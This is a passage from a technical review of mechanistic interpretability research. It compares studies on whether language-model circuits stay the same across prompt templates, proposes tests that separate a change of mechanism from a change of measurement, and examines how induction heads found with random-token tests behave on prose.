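The usual measure of overlap is the Jaccard index, the number of edges in both circuits divided by the number in at least one. Two circuits of 100 edges that share 20 have 180 distinct edges in total, so the index is 20/180, or 0.11. This is above chance, since two random sets of 100 edges in GPT-2 small would usually share none. The index also depends on the circuits' relative sizes, so a circuit of 100 edges that lies entirely inside one of 400 scores only 0.25.

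### Two groups of agreement sentences

Méloux, Portet and Peyrard had already questioned the stability of EAP-IG in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (2025). The method could return a different circuit for new prompts drawn from the same source. Paraphrasing the prompts could change the circuit dramatically, even when a person would consider the task the same.

Wu and colleagues examined these two effects separately. For resampling, they drew four sets of 1,000 prompts from about 10,000, used each set to search for a circuit, and compared the circuits in pairs. They kept templates separate and used two GPT-2 and two Pythia models. CEAP's circuits overlapped at least as much as EAP-IG's and often more, so some of the instability came from the scoring rule. But CEAP's circuits were not consistently more faithful.

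To study paraphrasing, the researchers took 1,000 prompts from a single task, written in several templates, and identified a circuit for each prompt separately. One such task was subject-verb agreement, in which the prompt stops just before a verb that must be singular or plural. The prompts followed 15 sentence patterns, each with a singular and a plural version. In GPT-2 small, these templates fell into two clear groups. Circuits overlapped substantially within a group but shared almost no edges across groups. On average, the circuits came within 0.2 of perfect faithfulness.

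Circuits also varied by template in Pythia-160M and in tasks with names or years. The evidence from name sentences in GPT-2 small is weaker, because those circuits did not meet the 0.2 standard even with 6,000 edges, about a fifth of the model's edges.

Different templates may require different steps, which could explain the two groups. In "The senator next to the ministers", the noun that determines the verb is near the beginning, so attention heads have to carry its number forward. In "The teachers the parent" (as in "The teachers the parent knows are late"), that noun is the last word, so its number is already available at the position where the model predicts the verb. If the groups follow this division, the model may be using one procedure for both and skipping a step that some sentences don't need.

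Wu and colleagues also tested two circuits on each other's prompts. One came from "The senators like to watch television shows and" and the other from "The teachers the parent". The circuits had 712 and 754 edges and a Jaccard index of 0.126, so they shared 164 edges, about ten times as many as expected by chance. The scores below are the probability of verbs with the right grammatical number minus that of verbs with the wrong one.

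| Prompt | Full model | Own circuit | Borrowed circuit |
|---|---|---|---|
| "The senators like to watch television shows and" | 0.35 | 0.34 | 0.26 |
| "The teachers the parent" | 0.12 | 0.07 | −0.22 |

Wu and colleagues read the −0.22 as a sign that the borrowed circuit pushed the model in the opposite direction. But the score should be below zero even if the circuit transmitted nothing, because the model would then respond to the altered prompt, "The teachers the parents", which calls for the other verb form. The comparison omits the model's baseline score on that prompt, so the borrowed circuit may have had no effect. Transfer in the other direction worked fairly well despite the low overlap.

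Wu and colleagues then asked whether a different kind of training would make models use one circuit for all templates. They tested sparse transformers, which researchers at OpenAI had trained on code with most weights forced to zero, because such models have smaller circuits. The tasks were to close a quotation with the right kind of quote mark and to continue after "else" or "elif" in Python. They compared a sparse and an ordinary model that predict text about equally well. For the quote task, the average overlap between templates was 0.31 in the sparse model and 0.37 in the ordinary one, and for the other task it was 0.39 in both. Among the sparse models, overlap between templates rose as the number of nonzero weights fell, but overlap between the two unrelated tasks rose too, so the sparsest models may just be reusing their few remaining components across tasks.

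### Circuits for 3,000 name sentences

Franco, Tassis and colleagues (2026), in *Finding Highly Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, also looked for a circuit for each prompt, but with a method that needs no altered prompt. They call it ACC++, after an earlier version named attention causal communication. It works backwards from the answer:

1. Find the components that directly raise the logit of the right name.
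2. Take a head from this set and the pair of tokens it links. Split what earlier components contribute to its query and key into separate signals, each from one component along one direction. The directions come from a decomposition of the head's query and key matrices.
3. Estimate how much each signal adds to the attention weight, including its effect on competing tokens. Remove the strongest signals until the weight falls below a threshold, and record the removed signals as edges.
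4. Repeat the procedure for the heads that supplied those signals, back to the first layer.

Franco and colleagues wrote 3,000 prompts like the one about Mary and John, with 15 wordings, two name orders and 100 examples of each combination. They traced a circuit for every prompt that a model answered correctly, then grouped the circuits by Jaccard distance (1 minus the Jaccard index).

In GPT-2 small, the circuits formed two groups by name order, one for prompts in which the correct name comes first ("Mary and John ... John") and one for prompts in which it comes second. Pythia-160M is about the same size, but its circuits grouped by wording, and name order had little consistent effect. In the larger Gemma-2 2B, wording and name order both had only a weak influence, and two prompts with the same wording had circuits nearly as different as two prompts picked at random.

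The groups appear more clearly in more detailed comparisons. They were sharpest when Franco and colleagues compared edges together with the direction of each signal, and less distinct when they compared edges or components alone. The level of detail also matters for the name circuit that Nainani and colleagues extended for extra mentions of "Mary". Its overlap with the original is complete for heads but only 85 per cent for connections.

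Franco and colleagues also took the most typical circuit from each group and measured how similar the signals entering the heads were. In GPT-2 small, head 3.2 in one name order receives much the same signal as head 4.7 in the other, so the two heads may perform the same function. In Pythia-160M, sentences about "working at" and "commuting to" a place belong to different groups, but mostly the same heads receive nearly the same signals, so the difference in edges seems to overstate the difference in computation.

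The strongest case for two mechanisms is in GPT-2 small, where name mover 9.9's incoming signals reverse with the name order. A language model labelled the signals by reading passages where they were strong. When the correct name comes second, four heads mark it as the second item in a pair, and 9.9 detects that mark. When it comes first, the labels refer more generally to parallel or repeated structure. Franco and colleagues conclude that GPT-2 small recognises parallel structure in at least two ways. The labels are only a rough guide, because only 63 per cent of the signals in this model passed the study's interpretability test. The two typical prompts also differ in wording, not just name order.

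GPT-2 small may instead follow one rule with a variable, the position that the S-inhibition heads steer the name movers away from. If the model represents "first" and "second" as opposite values along one direction, the signals will be opposite in the two name orders even though the rule is the same. The position signal also worked when Wang and colleagues patched it between the two name orders, which suggests that the name movers use the same encoding of position in both, although earlier heads could still produce it in different ways.

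### What the two studies conclude

Both studies reject the idea of a single circuit for a whole task, but they disagree about what should replace it. Franco and colleagues propose studying prompt families, which are groups of prompts with similar circuits, and representing each family by its most typical circuit. Wu and colleagues are more pessimistic because a task can have countless templates, and they doubt that anyone can find a circuit that covers them all. Someone who edits a circuit to change a model's behaviour therefore can't be sure how the model will respond to a new wording.

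Whether families are a useful unit depends on how quickly their number grows. If 15 wordings produce two families and 150 still produce two, a researcher can study both and expect most new sentences to fit, but she can't if every new wording adds a family. The evidence so far is mixed. The agreement templates in GPT-2 small form only two groups, which fits the findings of Franco and colleagues better than those of Wu and colleagues. The results for Gemma-2 2B are harder to reconcile with the idea of families, because neither wording nor name order divides its circuits cleanly.

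Wu and colleagues suggest defining a task as the set of prompts that engage the same circuit. This would replace human judgement with a measurement, but the definition is only as stable as the measurement. If the circuit search can return different circuits for identical prompts, the definition would split a single task into several.

### Different circuits for the same prompts

In *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026) looked for such cases. Their method trains an on/off switch for every edge, rewarding subgraphs that perform the task with few edges while everything else is set to zero. It then repeats the search on the same task, penalizing edges it has already used.

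On name sentences in GPT-2, this search produced two subgraphs of 1,158 and 1,289 edges. Both chose the right name every time, but they had only 96 edges in common, a Jaccard index of 0.041. Random sets of these sizes would share about 46. Removing either subgraph left the rest of the model with an accuracy of about 46 per cent, close to guessing. Chen and colleagues also ran the search 20 times without the penalty, changing only the random starting point. The circuits averaged 987 edges and almost perfect accuracy, but of the 6,560 edges that occurred in at least one circuit, only 20 occurred in all of them.

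Other search methods were unstable too. ACDC, which tests edges one at a time and removes those that hardly affect the output, returned different circuits when Chen and colleagues changed the order in which it visited the heads within a layer. EAP returned different circuits when only the names in the prompts changed. None of these differences came from the template, so a low Jaccard index alone cannot show that the model uses a different mechanism for a new template.

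Chen and colleagues go further and argue that the model contains many working mechanisms for the task, all active during normal use. This is harder to establish, because a subgraph that can perform a task alone may not be how the full model performs it. Their smallest circuit, for example, chooses the right name 86.7 per cent of the time with three edges, which lead from the input through the first MLP block to the value input of head 10.7 and on to the output.

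Head 10.7 is the copy suppressor, which lowers the logits of the words it attends to. In the three-edge circuit, its query and key receive no information about the words, so it should attend equally to all of them. "John" occurs twice and "Mary" once, so the head should lower the logit of "John" more, which would explain the high accuracy. In the intact model, however, this head attends mainly to "Mary" and lowers the logit of the right answer. The small circuit probably succeeds through a mechanism that the model doesn't normally use.

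Such shortcuts are easier when the prompts vary little. When Chen and colleagues banned the three edges, they found no circuit that exceeded 80 per cent on both name orders combined, but they found good circuits for each order alone. If every prompt has the same name order, a circuit can answer correctly by always choosing the first name, or always the second. Studies that search separately in each template run the same risk, because a circuit may rely on a regularity in the template that the model doesn't use.

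### Testing circuits on one another's inputs

*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* keeps the prompt's structure fixed and varies how common its words are. Each prompt lists unrelated words, then repeats the start of the list, and the model has to copy the word that came next. The researchers divided the vocabulary into four frequency bands and added a mixed condition. They ran ACDC three times in each condition on five Pythia models, which gave 75 circuits.

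Repeating the search within a band provides a baseline that many comparisons of templates lack. In the largest model, with 1.4 billion parameters, circuits from the same band had an average Jaccard index of 0.385, and circuits from different bands 0.366. The difference of 0.019 is statistically reliable, but nearly all of the mismatch between bands also occurs within a band. Without that baseline, the 0.366 could be misread as showing that 63 per cent of the edges depend on word frequency.

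The dissimilar circuits from one band were interchangeable. When the researchers tested a circuit on the prompts from another run, it kept between 99 and 102 per cent of its accuracy on average. They also took the edges that occurred in only one condition and added them to the edges common to all five. In the largest model, this raised accuracy by 76 percentage points on the condition the added edges came from and by 73 points on the others, so edges that looked specialised helped with almost any input. Edges that occurred in at least three conditions recovered nearly all of the circuits' accuracy in every model except the smallest.

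A test that finds no difference is convincing only if it can detect a difference when one exists. To check this, the researchers trained small transformers to copy a word from the prompt when given one cue and recall a memorised word when given another. Ablations confirmed that the models used different components for copying and recall, and the search and transfer tests detected the difference.

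The result doesn't settle the dispute about templates, because rare words change a prompt less than a new sentence structure does. Transfer was also uneven in the largest model, where circuits found on rarer words reached 92 per cent accuracy on common ones, and circuits found on common words reached 72 per cent on rarer ones. This is probably because the circuits for rarer words were larger and contained most of the edges in the circuits for common words. The researchers repeated the main tests on subject-verb agreement, but again varied word frequency and kept one sentence pattern. Their results are therefore compatible with Wu and colleagues' finding of two groups of templates.

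The result also depends on which connections are kept when a circuit is tested. Many studies keep all outgoing connections of any component that has at least one edge in the circuit. For the edges common to all conditions in the largest model, this rule gave accuracy 85 percentage points higher than keeping only those edges. The looser rule could make incomplete circuits look equally good and hide real differences between them.

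Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, tested whether circuits transfer when the prompt itself changes. They wrote 32 variants of four tasks, changing the syntax, the complexity or the subject matter. For example, they varied the name sentences by using three people instead of two, the passive voice, or letters in place of names. They used EAP-IG to find circuits in GPT-2 small, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model and an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, keeping 5 per cent of the edges. They then tested 136 pairs of variants.

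| Result | Pairs | Median Jaccard index |
|---|---|---|
| Each circuit works on the other variant | 43 | 0.54 |
| Only one circuit works on the other variant | 86 | 0.55 |
| Neither circuit works on the other variant | 7 | 0.45 |

Overlap predicted transfer poorly. Pairs that worked in only one direction shared as many edges as pairs that worked in both. Only the seven pairs that failed in both directions had clearly less overlap, and theirs was still far above the 0.03 expected by chance.

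These seven pairs are the best evidence in any of the five studies that changing the prompt can change the mechanism. Four involve name sentences, and three involve recalling which object is in which box. The 86 one-way results are harder to interpret. Rai and colleagues counted any loss larger than sampling noise as a failed transfer, so the group includes both small and large losses. In Qwen, a circuit for recalling the first object in a list had a faithfulness of 0.93 on its own prompts and 0.27 when the question was about the eighth object. A one-way failure may also mean that one variant needs everything the other needs and something more.

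Rai and colleagues also show the opposite error, in which one circuit combines two mechanisms. In Llama, a circuit found on addition problems had a faithfulness score of 0.92 on addition and −0.17 on the box task. A circuit found on an equal mixture of the two scored 0.92 on addition and 0.70 on the box task. Nearly all of its edges came from the circuits found on each task separately, so the search had merged them. Good faithfulness across several templates therefore doesn't prove that the templates share a mechanism.

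To avoid such mixtures, Rai and colleagues group prompts by their edge scores before searching for circuits, an idea similar to prompt families. The grouping separated the two variants in all seven pairs that had failed in both directions. The new circuits clearly covered different variants in four of these pairs, compared with two when prompts were grouped at random. For the other 129 pairs, grouping by edge scores was not consistently better than random grouping, so the method seems to detect only the clearest differences.

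### Separating a change of mechanism from a change of measurement

An experiment on this question would need at least two templates and several circuit searches on each, with new prompts and more than one search method. All the circuits should be similar in size and in faithfulness on their own template. The researcher would then run four tests.

| Test | If only the measurement changed | If the mechanism changed |
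|---|---|---|
| Compare overlap within and between templates | About the same | Clearly lower between templates |
| Run each circuit on the other template | It works about as well as on its own | It works much worse |
| Remove the edges specific to one template from the intact model | Both templates suffer equally, or neither does | That template suffers more |
| Copy an intermediate signal from one template to the other | The answer follows the signal | The signal has little or no consistent effect |

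Comparing overlap only shows whether there is anything to explain. The transfer test is stronger, but S2 hacking can let an isolated circuit succeed on sentences that mislead the full model. Removing edges from the intact model avoids this problem. The most convincing result would be a double dissociation, in which removing one set of edges harms performance on the first template much more than on the second, and removing the other set does the reverse. If neither removal harms performance, backup heads may be compensating, and the researcher should rule this out by holding later heads at their normal outputs.

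The researcher has to copy a signal from an earlier step, because near the end of the network the final position already contains the answer, and copying that would work even if the two templates had reached it by different mechanisms. For agreement sentences, she could copy the signal that the subject is plural, taken before the model has started to favour a verb. In "The teachers the parent", that signal may never move between words, so she would have to insert it at "parent" and see whether the model switches to a plural verb.

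The experiment would take a lot of computing. The 75 circuits in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* took about 736 GPU-hours, for a single task with one kind of prompt. A smaller first experiment could compare the two name orders in GPT-2 small, where the position signal has already passed the copying test. The missing step is to remove the edges that Franco and colleagues found in only one order and measure how much performance drops in both. If the heads that mark the second item in a pair matter only when the correct name comes second, GPT-2 small has two ways of producing a signal that the name movers read in the same way.

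## Induction heads in random sequences and in prose

Induction heads typically contribute to tasks like the one in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, which is to continue a repeated list. An induction head attends to the token that followed an earlier occurrence of the current token, and makes the model more likely to predict that token again. Researchers find these heads using repeated sequences of random tokens, which are unlike anything people write, so the heads are a good case for checking what an artificial test can predict about behavior in prose.

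### How two heads continue a sequence

Suppose the text so far is "fig rope nine fig", and each word is one token. Two heads in different layers can together predict "rope":

1. At "rope", a head in an earlier layer attends to the preceding token and adds information about "fig" to the residual stream.
2. At the second "fig", the induction head has a query that matches keys carrying the information "the token before this one was 'fig'". Its highest score is therefore for "rope".
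3. The induction head copies "rope" to the second "fig", which raises the logit of "rope".

The first head is one of the preceding-token heads that Trott tracked in Pythia models. The second head needs it, because otherwise the stream at "rope" would contain nothing about "fig". *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (2025) trained a model with only two heads, one in each of two layers, and no MLP blocks. The model still learned to predict labels from earlier item-label pairs.

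Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022) introduced the random-token test in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*. They also checked the mechanism by changing the architecture. One-layer models normally gain little from a longer context. They blended each token's key with the key of the token before it, which does the first head's job automatically. With this change, one-layer models showed the improvement that otherwise requires two layers.

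GPT-2 may also use a different mechanism. In this mechanism, an earlier head attends from the second "fig" to the first and copies its position, and the induction head attends to the position after it. Both mechanisms produce the same attention from "fig" to "rope", so recording only this attention doesn't show which mechanism produced it.

### Why researchers repeat random tokens

In a novel, a head that attends from "Mrs" to an earlier "Dursley" might be matching the two occurrences of "Mrs", or it might attend to any surname after a title or any name that is frequent in the chapter. Olsson and colleagues were particularly concerned about heads that attend to any earlier word that would fit next. In a random sequence, no grammar or topic makes one word fit better than another, and neither does frequency if all tokens are equally likely. *Linking In-context Learning in Transformers to Human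 Episodic Memory* (2024) gives the same reason for using random tokens, and adds that they resemble the word lists in experiments on human recall.

The prefix-matching score measures the attention. For a random sequence of R tokens followed by an exact copy, the score of head h is

score(h) = (1/R) · Σᵢ₌₁ᴿ A_h(R + i, i + 1)

A_h(R + i, i + 1) is the attention weight from the i-th token of the copy to the token that followed its first occurrence. If R is 4 and the four weights are 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.8, the score is 0.8. *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining* (2025) uses R = 50, a common length. A head that spread its attention evenly over all available tokens would then score about 0.014.

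An induction head must also copy, meaning that it raises the logit of the token it attends to. Both properties come in degrees, so the number of induction heads depends on the cutoff. *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (2026) required a head to be in the top 5 per cent on both scores, and 7 of the 1,024 heads in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct qualified. Because this cutoff is relative, about 51 heads will always pass on each score, however strong or weak they are.

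Random tokens don't rule out every alternative explanation. With R fixed at 50, the right token is always 49 positions back, so a head that always attended to that position, regardless of the tokens, would get a perfect score. Varying R would distinguish such a head from an induction head.

In a random sequence, the current token has usually occurred only once before, so there is only one continuation to copy. *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) points out that in prose, words like "the" or "New" can have many different continuations within one text. A head that copies from an earlier "the" has to attend to the right occurrence, and the random-token score doesn't measure how well it does this.

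### Early evidence that the heads do more than copy

Olsson and colleagues trained 34 models and found that induction heads formed abruptly, mostly between 2.5 and 5 billion training tokens. In the same period, the models became much better at using context, as measured by how much lower their prediction error was at the 500th token of a text than at the 50th. This gap rose from less than 0.15 to about 0.4 nats. At 0.4 nats, the right token is typically about 1.5 times as probable at the later position. In small models without MLP blocks, ablations suggested that almost all of the gap depended on induction heads. They had no ablations for their largest models.

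*Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation* reports a related result for three Pythia models. Early in training, until around the time induction heads appeared, replacing the heads' attention with its average for each pair of token types hardly changed the models' error on real text. Both results concern ordinary text, but they rely on timing, and other abilities may have developed in the same period.

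Olsson and colleagues also looked at what individual heads did in a model with 13 billion parameters. All three heads in the table passed the random-token test.

| What the head does in other text | Prefix-matching score | Copying score |
|---|---|---|
| Copies repeated names and phrases | 0.75 | 0.89 |
| Attends to the matching word in a translation | 0.85 | 0.20 |
| Attends to an earlier example of the same pattern | 0.94 | 0.69 |

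The third head processed lines of words from certain categories, with each line followed by a number for its type. From "January bird", it attended mainly to "April fish", which has the same pattern, and not to "grey bird", which shares a word. On similar problems, about 65 per cent of its attention went to the right positions. It also had the highest prefix-matching score of the three, so a high score doesn't mean that a head can only copy literally. The researchers acknowledge that they picked these examples by hand, and the examples don't show how common such heads are.

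Even in very small models, exact one-token matching does not fully describe what induction heads do. Adam Scherlis of Redwood Research tested this description on a two-layer model and reported the results in a comment published with the paper. He replaced the induction head's attention scores with a simple rule that attended to the first token and to exact one-token matches. The rule recovered about 65 per cent of the performance lost by removing the head. Adding two-token matches recovered another 10 per cent, which left a quarter unexplained. The corresponding rule for the preceding-token head recovered 99 per cent.

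### Copying tokens and copying words

Random tokens can't show whether a head copies whole words, because they don't form any. Feucht, Todd and colleagues (2025), in *The Dual-Route Model of Induction*, looked for heads that do. Their method uses words that the tokenizer splits, such as "waxwing", which becomes "w", "ax" and "wing":

1. Write a prompt with random tokens followed by "waxwing". After a line break, repeat the random tokens and add only "w".
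2. Write a second prompt with the same second half but different random tokens in place of the whole first half, so that "waxwing" no longer appears.
3. Run both prompts. Copy one head's output from the first to the second, at the token just before the final "w".
4. Measure how much this raises the probability of "ax" after "w".

The average increase over 1,024 names and phrases is the head's concept-copying score. A head that promotes "ax" has probably carried information about the whole word, because a head that copied only the next token would promote "w", which is already in the prompt. For the token-copying score, Feucht and colleagues replaced the word with random tokens and measured the probability of the first one. They drew these tokens from shuffled documents, because a uniform sample of the vocabulary can include tokens that rarely appeared in training.

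In Llama-2-7b, heads that scored higher on token copying tended to score lower on concept copying. The two kinds of head also attended to different parts of a word. When the next word was "windowpane", for example, token heads attended to its first token and concept heads to its last, where the model has processed the whole word. A researcher who used only the prefix-matching score would miss many of the concept heads.

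The concept-copying scores are tiny. The top head in Llama-2-7b raised the probability of the second piece by 0.0011, several times more than any other head did. The ablations provide much stronger evidence. Feucht and colleagues gave the model a numbered list of ten words and had it complete a second list of copies, translations, synonyms or antonyms. They replaced the outputs of the highest-scoring heads with averages.

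| Task in Llama-2-7b | Without token heads | Without concept heads |
|---|---|---|
| Copy random tokens | Fails | Little change |
| Copy English words | Little change | Little change |
| Translate, or give synonyms or antonyms | Little change | Accuracy falls |

The middle row matters most for prose. The model can copy English words by either route, so removing the token heads has little effect on accuracy even if the model normally uses them. Removing them also changes how the model copies, which accuracy on single words doesn't measure. With 32 token heads removed, Llama-2-7b paraphrased a sentence it was supposed to repeat and left out the phrase "not without pleasure".

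The concept heads also passed a transfer test, unlike any of the heads Quirke studied. Feucht and colleagues copied the outputs of about 80 concept heads from a Spanish-to-Italian prompt about the word for "child" into a Japanese-to-Chinese prompt about another word. The model answered with the Chinese word for "child", so the outputs carried a meaning that the model could express in another language.

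The division is clearer in some models than in others. Removing token heads also damaged translation in Pythia-6.9b, and removing concept heads also damaged the copying of random tokens in OLMo-2-7b. Some heads belong to both groups, and the contrast is weaker for words that are a single token. The tasks were mostly lists, so they show what the two groups can contribute but not how often a model needs each one in a novel or a news report.

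### Removing the heads on web text

Xu (2026), in *Spectral Probe-Circuits*, used random sequences to select heads and then removed those heads on ordinary text. Each random sequence had 256 tokens, with a pair A B in the filler and A again at the end. Xu selected heads whose attention to B was at least 50 times an even share. An even share is about 1/255, so the threshold was roughly 20 per cent of a head's attention.

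In OLMoE, a model that uses about 1 billion of its 7 billion parameters for each token, 4 of the 256 heads qualified. The intact model predicted B correctly in only 4.8 per cent of the sequences, and it never did so without the four heads. But removing four random heads from the same layers also cut accuracy, to 1.3 per cent, so removing the four qualifying heads lowered accuracy only 1.4 times as much. The ratio could hardly have been higher, since accuracy can't fall by more than 4.8 points and removing the random heads already lowered it by 3.5. This experiment alone is weak evidence that the four heads are special.

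Xu then ran the model on passages from OpenWebText and scored only the positions where the correct next token had already appeared in the passage. At these positions, removing the four heads chosen on random sequences reduced accuracy 7.5 times as much as removing random heads from the same layers, and reduced the logit of the correct token 13.5 times as much.

Xu reports only the two ratios for this test, and they don't show how large the damage was. The same ratio would result if removing the random heads lowered accuracy by 0.4 percentage points and removing the four heads lowered it by 3, or if the drops were 4 and 30 points. The ratios also depend on which random heads serve as the control. In a related test on OLMoE with a lower cutoff, removing eight different random sets left accuracy on the artificial task between 3.85 and 15.6 per cent, compared with 4.8 per cent for the intact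 model. A ratio based on one random set could therefore change a good deal if another set were used.

The choice of positions affects the result. If a passage contains "the lamb" and later "a lamb", the second "lamb" counts as a repeated token, but the pair "a lamb" has not appeared before. Many of the scored positions may therefore have had no one-token match, which would make the heads look less important than they are where a match exists.

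However, the filter leaves out positions where copying gives the wrong answer. Olsson and colleagues describe one such case in the first paragraph of *Harry Potter*. "Mrs" is followed by "Dursley" twice and then by "Potter", and models became worse at predicting "Potter" once induction heads had formed. Xu's test measures how much the heads help when repetition is a good guide, but not how much they worsen predictions when it isn't.

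Another of Xu's ablations supports the two-head mechanism. Removing eight preceding-token heads from Pythia 1B reduced its accuracy on the random sequences from 4.05 per cent to zero, while removing randomly chosen heads from the same layers resulted in an accuracy of 4.4 per cent.

### How much attention goes to induction in novels

Oskin (2026), in *Retrofitting Unbounded Context onto Stock Language Models*, recorded the attention of all 1,024 heads in Mistral-7B while the model read 100 passages of 2,048 tokens from four Project Gutenberg novels. At each of 102,400 query tokens, he sorted every head's attention by target, using categories such as the preceding token, nearby tokens, and the token that followed the previous occurrence of the current one, which is the classic target of an induction head.

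He first set aside the attention sinks, tokens such as the marker that opens a text, which receive a lot of attention but contribute little to the output. They took about 60 per cent of all attention. The classic induction target received 1.7 per cent of the remainder, or about 0.7 per cent of the total. The preceding token received 8.1 per cent of the remainder, and other tokens up to eight positions back received 18.1 per cent.

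The 1.7 per cent is only a rough measure of induction. It counts only the most recent occurrence of the current token, so it leaves out heads that copy from an earlier one. It also includes attention unrelated to matching, because a head that spreads its attention widely will give some to the induction target by chance. To separate the effect of matching from chance, Oskin divided the attention to each matching token by the head's average attention to tokens at the same distance, so a value of 1 means that the match makes no difference.

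| Tokens that match | All heads | Head 0 in layer 18 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.71 | 20.7 |
| 2 | 3.80 | 176.3 |
| 3 or more | 4.6 | 147.0 |

If the text so far ends in "to pay the", an earlier "the" gives a match of one token, and an earlier "pay the" gives a match of two. The average response more than doubled when two tokens matched instead of one. Of the 107 heads that responded strongly to a single matching token, 101 responded at least 1.5 times as strongly to longer matches. Longer matches are better evidence of what comes next, especially after common words. The weaker response to single-token matches may also help explain the low accuracy on Xu's sequences, where A B gives a match of only one token. In the standard test, the match grows longer with every token of the copy, so the score mixes responses to short and long matches.

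The heads with the strongest long-range responses also attended to some occurrences over others in ways that word matching doesn't explain. Oskin used half of the novels to pick 16 heads and the other half to test a rule that predicts whatever followed the earlier occurrence of the current token that these heads attended to. Adding this rule to a forecast that used no attention raised agreement with the model's top prediction by about 1.6 percentage points. Copying from the most recent occurrence raised it by only 0.6 or 0.7 points, depending on which half was used.

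In about a tenth of the cases where the rule made a prediction, it agreed with the model, while the prediction from the occurrence with the longest match did not. In roughly four out of five of these, the word before the occurrence the heads attended to differed from the word before the current token. After "said the", for example, they attended to a much earlier "the" in "said my convict to the sergeant". The heads matched one word exactly, but which occurrence they attended to seemed to depend on the scene. Oskin removed no heads, however, so the model may have reached the same predictions in another way.

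### Why a small share can have a large effect

Xu's results make the heads look important, while Oskin's make induction look marginal. The two sets of results come from different models and kinds of text, but both could be true even in one model because the measurements average over different things.

| Measurement | Heads | Positions |
|---|---|---|
| Prefix-matching score | One at a time | Only those with a certain match |
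| Xu's ablation | Four selected heads | Those whose next token has already appeared |
| Oskin's share of attention | All 1,024 | All sampled positions |

Suppose a model has 1,000 heads and a useful match occurs at 10 per cent of positions. Ten induction heads give the right token 60 per cent of their attention at those positions and none elsewhere. If every head's attention counts equally, the share of all attention spent on induction is

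10/1,000 × 0.10 × 0.60 = 0.0006

or 0.06 per cent. Yet the ten heads may be the only ones that tell the model which word to repeat. If removing them cuts the probability of that word from 0.7 to 0.2, the effect is very large at those positions. Averaged over the whole text, it is a fall of 0.05, and a researcher who looked only at the average could easily miss how much depends on the heads when a match occurs.

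A small attention weight can also change the prediction if the token has a large value vector, and much of a head's attention can have little effect. In Mistral-7B, a typical head put at least 90 per cent of its attention on sinks at about 4 per cent of positions, and a quarter of the heads did so at more than 22 per cent of positions.

Some heads also do much more induction than an average over all heads would suggest. Head 0 in layer 18 put 51 per cent of its attention, excluding sinks, on tokens that followed an earlier match, so induction is a large part of what it does on novels. For head 29 in layer 22, which also responds more strongly to longer matches, the figure was 4 per cent. Both heads attend more to a token when it continues a match, but calling the second simply an induction head would be misleading.

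The random-token test measures how strongly a head attends to the right token when there is a match. To describe the head's role in prose, a researcher also needs to know how often there is a match when the head is active. A head could score 0.9 on random tokens and still be active in prose mostly for other reasons, because matches are rare in the text or because the head also responds to other patterns when the text has grammar and meaning. A researcher could measure both figures on the same passages, and also ablate the heads at every position where the current word has occurred before. These ablations would have to include cases like "Mrs Potter", where the earlier continuation is wrong, and would show how often the heads worsen the model's predictions as well as how often they improve them.
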